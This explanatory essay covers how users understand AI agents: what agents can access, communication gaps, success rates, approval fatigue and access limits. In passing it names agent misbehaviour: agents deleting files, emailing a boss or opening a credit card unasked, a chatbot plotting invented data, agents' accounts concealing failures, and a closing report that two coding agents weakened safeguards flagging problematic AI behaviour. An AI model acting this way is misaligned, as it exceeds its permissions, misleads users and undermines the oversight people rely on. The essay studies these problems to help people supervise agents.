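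Some of an agent's steps change things outside the conversation. If a chatbot recommends the wrong hotel, the user loses nothing until she books it, but an agent may already have booked it. Users therefore need to know what an agent can reach and change, as well as how often it is right.

### How a password file gets out

Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore. This mistake could harm the programmer even if the agent does its work perfectly.

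Programmers use Git to keep a history of a project and share it with others. Many projects also need a file of passwords, which should stay out of the shared history. The programmer adds the file's name to .gitignore, a list of files for Git to leave out. This list affects only Git. The file is still on her disk, where any program running under her account can normally open it.

She thinks of .gitignore as a list of private files because it has kept her passwords out of everything she has shared. One day her program can't connect to its database, and she asks the agent to find out why. The agent reads the program's settings, finds a reference to the password file and opens that too. The model runs on another company's servers, so the file's contents are sent there. The agent then corrects a typo in the database's address, and the program works.

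Nothing she sees afterwards would make her suspicious. If the mistake was in the password file itself, Git won't list the correction among the day's changes, because she set it to ignore that file. She can undo the agent's edits but not the disclosure. She could still change the passwords, but only if she knew she needed to.

To prevent this, she needed to know that the agent could open whatever her account could open, and that the text of any file it opened would go to the company that runs the model. She could then have blocked the agent from the file or kept the real passwords on another machine, without knowing how a language model chooses its words.

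Testing the agent might not have helped her. Suppose its search tool skips files listed in .gitignore but its command line does not. If she asks it to search the project for her password and it finds nothing, she will be more confident in her mistake. *User Misconceptions of LLM Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2026) identifies this kind of inconsistency as a source of false beliefs, since tools such as web search and code execution are available only in some assistants and situations.

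### What 24 employees knew about a chatbot that searches

*Building Appropriate Mental Models* (Brachman, Kunde and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler agent, a chatbot that looks up information in response to questions in ordinary language. The 24 participants worked for a large international technology company. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, a blog post about the study, 17 of them described the chatbot in terms of search, and only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models.

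The 17 were right that the chatbot searched, but someone who thinks only of search may overlook that the system then chooses among the sources and writes an answer from them. Participants wanted to know more about this part, especially how the chatbot found and ranked sources. Many judged answers by simple signs such as length, and they were often highly confident in wrong answers, as people in earlier chatbot studies had been.

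Sixteen participants wanted more detail about the system's reasoning, but five of them did not open the details the chatbot offered. That is too few people to show much, and they may have been short of time or missed the option. Still, their behaviour is a reason to be careful with surveys in which users ask for more transparency.

The study also doesn't show what people understand about agents that can delete files or spend money, because its chatbot could only look things up. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people thinking aloud as they used commercial agents. The participants generally completed their tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but the agents' abilities did not match what the participants expected, and the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication.

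### What user and agent have to communicate

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems that arise between users and agents, five of which concern what the user needs to learn from the agent.

| When | What the user needs to know | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | What can the agent do? | A chatbot that can browse the web draws a chart from invented data |
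| Before an action | What is it about to do? | An agent that manages storage deletes project documents it has classed as obsolete |
| During the task | What is it doing now? | An agent planning a holiday emails the user's boss to ask for a raise |
| Afterwards | Did it change anything else? | An agent booking a flight also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal |
| Afterwards | Did it achieve the goal? | A literature review leaves out important papers |

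Most of these examples are imaginary, and the list comes from the researchers' experience of building agents and from earlier literature, not from an experiment. The chart example is real. The researchers asked ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset about leaves, and it plotted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse the web would not have had enough detail to predict this.

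Developers could describe such conditions in a document, but few people would read it. The document OpenAI published about GPT-4 is more than 60 pages long, and it describes the model but not every tool that someone might connect to it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a short display of the tools and data an agent can use would be easier to take in, though it might still miss details like the one behind the chart.

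Users can also struggle to convey three things: their goal, their preferences about how the agent reaches it, and what the agent should do differently next time. A traveller may specify a city, an airline and meeting times, and still get a luxury resort far from the meetings if the agent plans a holiday instead of a business trip. Preferences are harder still to convey, because nobody can list every harmful thing an agent should avoid. For example, a user who wants a cheap flight would not think to write "don't open a credit card in my name".

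The remaining four problems affect communication in both directions. Users need ways to check that they and the agent have understood each other. They also need reasonably consistent behaviour, the right amount of detail, and some say over which past conversations the agent draws on. These needs can conflict, since an agent that reports everything makes checking possible in principle but may cause the user to miss an important report. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that runs a user's social media accounts sends dozens of updates a day. The user misses one about a rescheduled post, which then appears during a sensitive event and causes a backlash.

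### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

How people write instructions for an agent reveals what they believe about it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to imagine handing over a project that would take a few months. All had extensive experience with coding agents or long-running research tools. Each chose a project, such as a gesture-controlled musical instrument or a home renovation, and wrote one brief for a human colleague and another for an AI system, spending 20 minutes on each. The human brief served partly as a baseline, and the researchers varied which came first.

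The briefs for AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for colleagues. According to the researchers, participants gave colleagues a direction and let them choose how to proceed, but left the AI less freedom. All 16 participants specified in detail what the AI should produce, and eight told it which sources to use. The person renovating a home, for example, named the city's building and planning departments. Many also specified when the AI had to stop and report.

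In interviews, participants explained these instructions with a fairly consistent mental model in which an AI follows the letter of an instruction and misses its purpose. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead" when it should stop and ask. One participant therefore required daily reports, then had to add that the AI was otherwise free to explore. No participant told a human colleague this, because they assumed the colleague already knew.

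The difference in length reflects more than distrust. Participants thought of a colleague's attention as scarce and an AI's as almost unlimited, so they had less reason to be brief with the AI. The participant who required daily reports gave the AI everything in the colleague's brief, plus further instructions. People may also have expected to work out the details with a colleague in later conversations.

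The study can't show whether the participants' mental model was sound, because nobody ran the briefs through an agent. An agent might have done just as well with the 175-word version. Bansal and colleagues point out that detailed instructions may even prevent an agent from trying another approach or recovering from a failure. These experienced users had also formed their habits with earlier models, and if they always write out every step, they have little chance to discover that a newer model no longer needs it.

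Participants liked not having to motivate the AI or maintain a relationship with it, as they would have to with a colleague, but they wanted it to question an unclear request before starting work. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent could first produce a rough draft of the result, or run quickly through the whole task as a test, so that the user finds out early what the brief left out. The user could then correct a misunderstanding without having to predict it.

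### Why one success rate is not enough

A user deciding what to delegate might look for the agent's success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes such rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use agents. Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents needed no human intervention to complete an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The figure was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

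Any average of the two success rates depends on the mix of tasks. If four fifths of a team's tasks involve monitoring and the rest involve serving code, its agents will succeed 68% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, they will succeed 36% of the time. A researcher can't tell from either average whether to give an agent a particular task.

Success also varied with the length of the task and changed quickly.

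| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the agents may have improved less than the table suggests. If the agents did improve, a user who still relies on her impressions from March will delegate too little. But if the researchers learned which tasks to hand over, a newcomer who delegates at random should expect worse results than the October figures.

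Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the task, an agent will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Real agents can catch and fix some mistakes, for example by running tests, so their success rate may fall more slowly. But a user who has watched an agent get ten steps right in a row has learned little about how it will do over a hundred.

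An agent can be useful even if it can't finish a task "without human intervention." One that needs a single correction in a six-hour task fails that test but may still save most of a day. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI required human intervention, so someone directing an agent on such a task should plan to be available.

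Users also can't tell from a success rate how they would find out about a failure. Broken serving code may crash at once, but if an agent monitoring a training run misses a problem, the screen looks the same as if there were none. The task with the 79% success rate may therefore need more checking than the one with 25%, depending on what else would reveal a mistake and how much harm an undetected one would do.

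### Do approval prompts give control?

Many agents ask the user to approve certain actions before taking them. In principle, this restores the user's chance to reject an output before it does harm, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that in practice it often does not. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue.

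Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a careful decision takes 20 seconds. The user would spend 67 minutes a day on approvals, and some decisions could take longer. To judge whether the agent should delete a folder, for example, she may need to know what is in it, what the agent has done so far and what it plans to do next. As Mitchell and colleagues note, this information is spread over the agent's plans, written reasoning, tool requests and their results, and it arrives faster than people can read it. She cannot rely on the agent's own account instead, because it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and it may conceal failures.

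Users are also delegating more work to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. The number of users grew fastest outside software development, so many new users may be less able to judge an agent's request to run a command. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and two others were paid contractors.

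These figures measure how much people delegate, not how carefully they supervise. Even a log of every approval and interruption would be hard to interpret without knowing which actions were harmful. Experienced users who approve more requests without reading them may have become careless or learned which requests are safe. If they interrupt more often, they may be watching more closely or giving the agent harder work.

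The paper's larger claim is that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them over time. The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim with research on other kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and developers' own reports. Theirs is a position paper and does not include an experiment. The evidence that people can't read everything is much more direct than the evidence that months of supervising agents will erode their skills.

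### Lack of understanding and lack of attention

When a user approves something harmful, she may have read the request and not seen the danger, or not have read it properly. The chance that she catches the problem is

chance of catching it = chance of reading the request properly × chance of recognizing the problem once she has read it

With made-up figures, a lesson about what the agent can access and a cut in the number of requests have very different effects.

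| | Reads it properly | Recognizes the problem | Catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| After the lesson | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| After the cut in requests | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| After both | 90% | 100% | 90% |

A perfect lesson would still leave this user missing nine out of ten problems. The programmer with the password file could be in the opposite position. Suppose the agent asks to run her program's start-up script, which prints all its settings, including passwords. She could study that request for an hour and still approve it, because she believes the agent can't see the passwords. The wording of a request matters too, since she would probably have noticed the problem at once if the agent had asked to open the password file by name.

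To find out why people miss harmful requests, an employer could show them one on its own, with plenty of time, and later mix a similar one into an ordinary day's work. People who miss the first need to learn how to recognize such requests. Those who catch it but miss the second need fewer requests or more time.

The two problems can also worsen each other. A user who knows that the agent works on a copy of her files can safely skim its requests to edit them and save her attention for requests to send something out. People who are short of attention, in turn, adopt simple beliefs that make reading seem unnecessary. Developers in one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are hard to unlearn because they save time and are often right.

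Agents can reduce fatigue by asking users less often. Bansal and colleagues propose that agents ask before costly or irreversible actions and perhaps go ahead with the rest. Petridis and colleagues suggest check-ins when an agent reaches a milestone or meets an ambiguity, and some of their participants also wanted check-ins to slow the AI down so that they could keep up. But if the agent decides which actions are risky, it may misjudge an action and therefore not ask about it. The storage agent in the earlier example would not have asked about files it had classed as obsolete.

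Limits on access avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on the agent's judgment or on the user's attention at the time. An agent that can't open the password file needs no approval prompt about it. The user has to understand the agent's access once, when she sets the limit, instead of 200 times a day. She also has to know whether the agent can change the limit, because a list of forbidden files gives little protection if it is in a folder the agent can edit. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.
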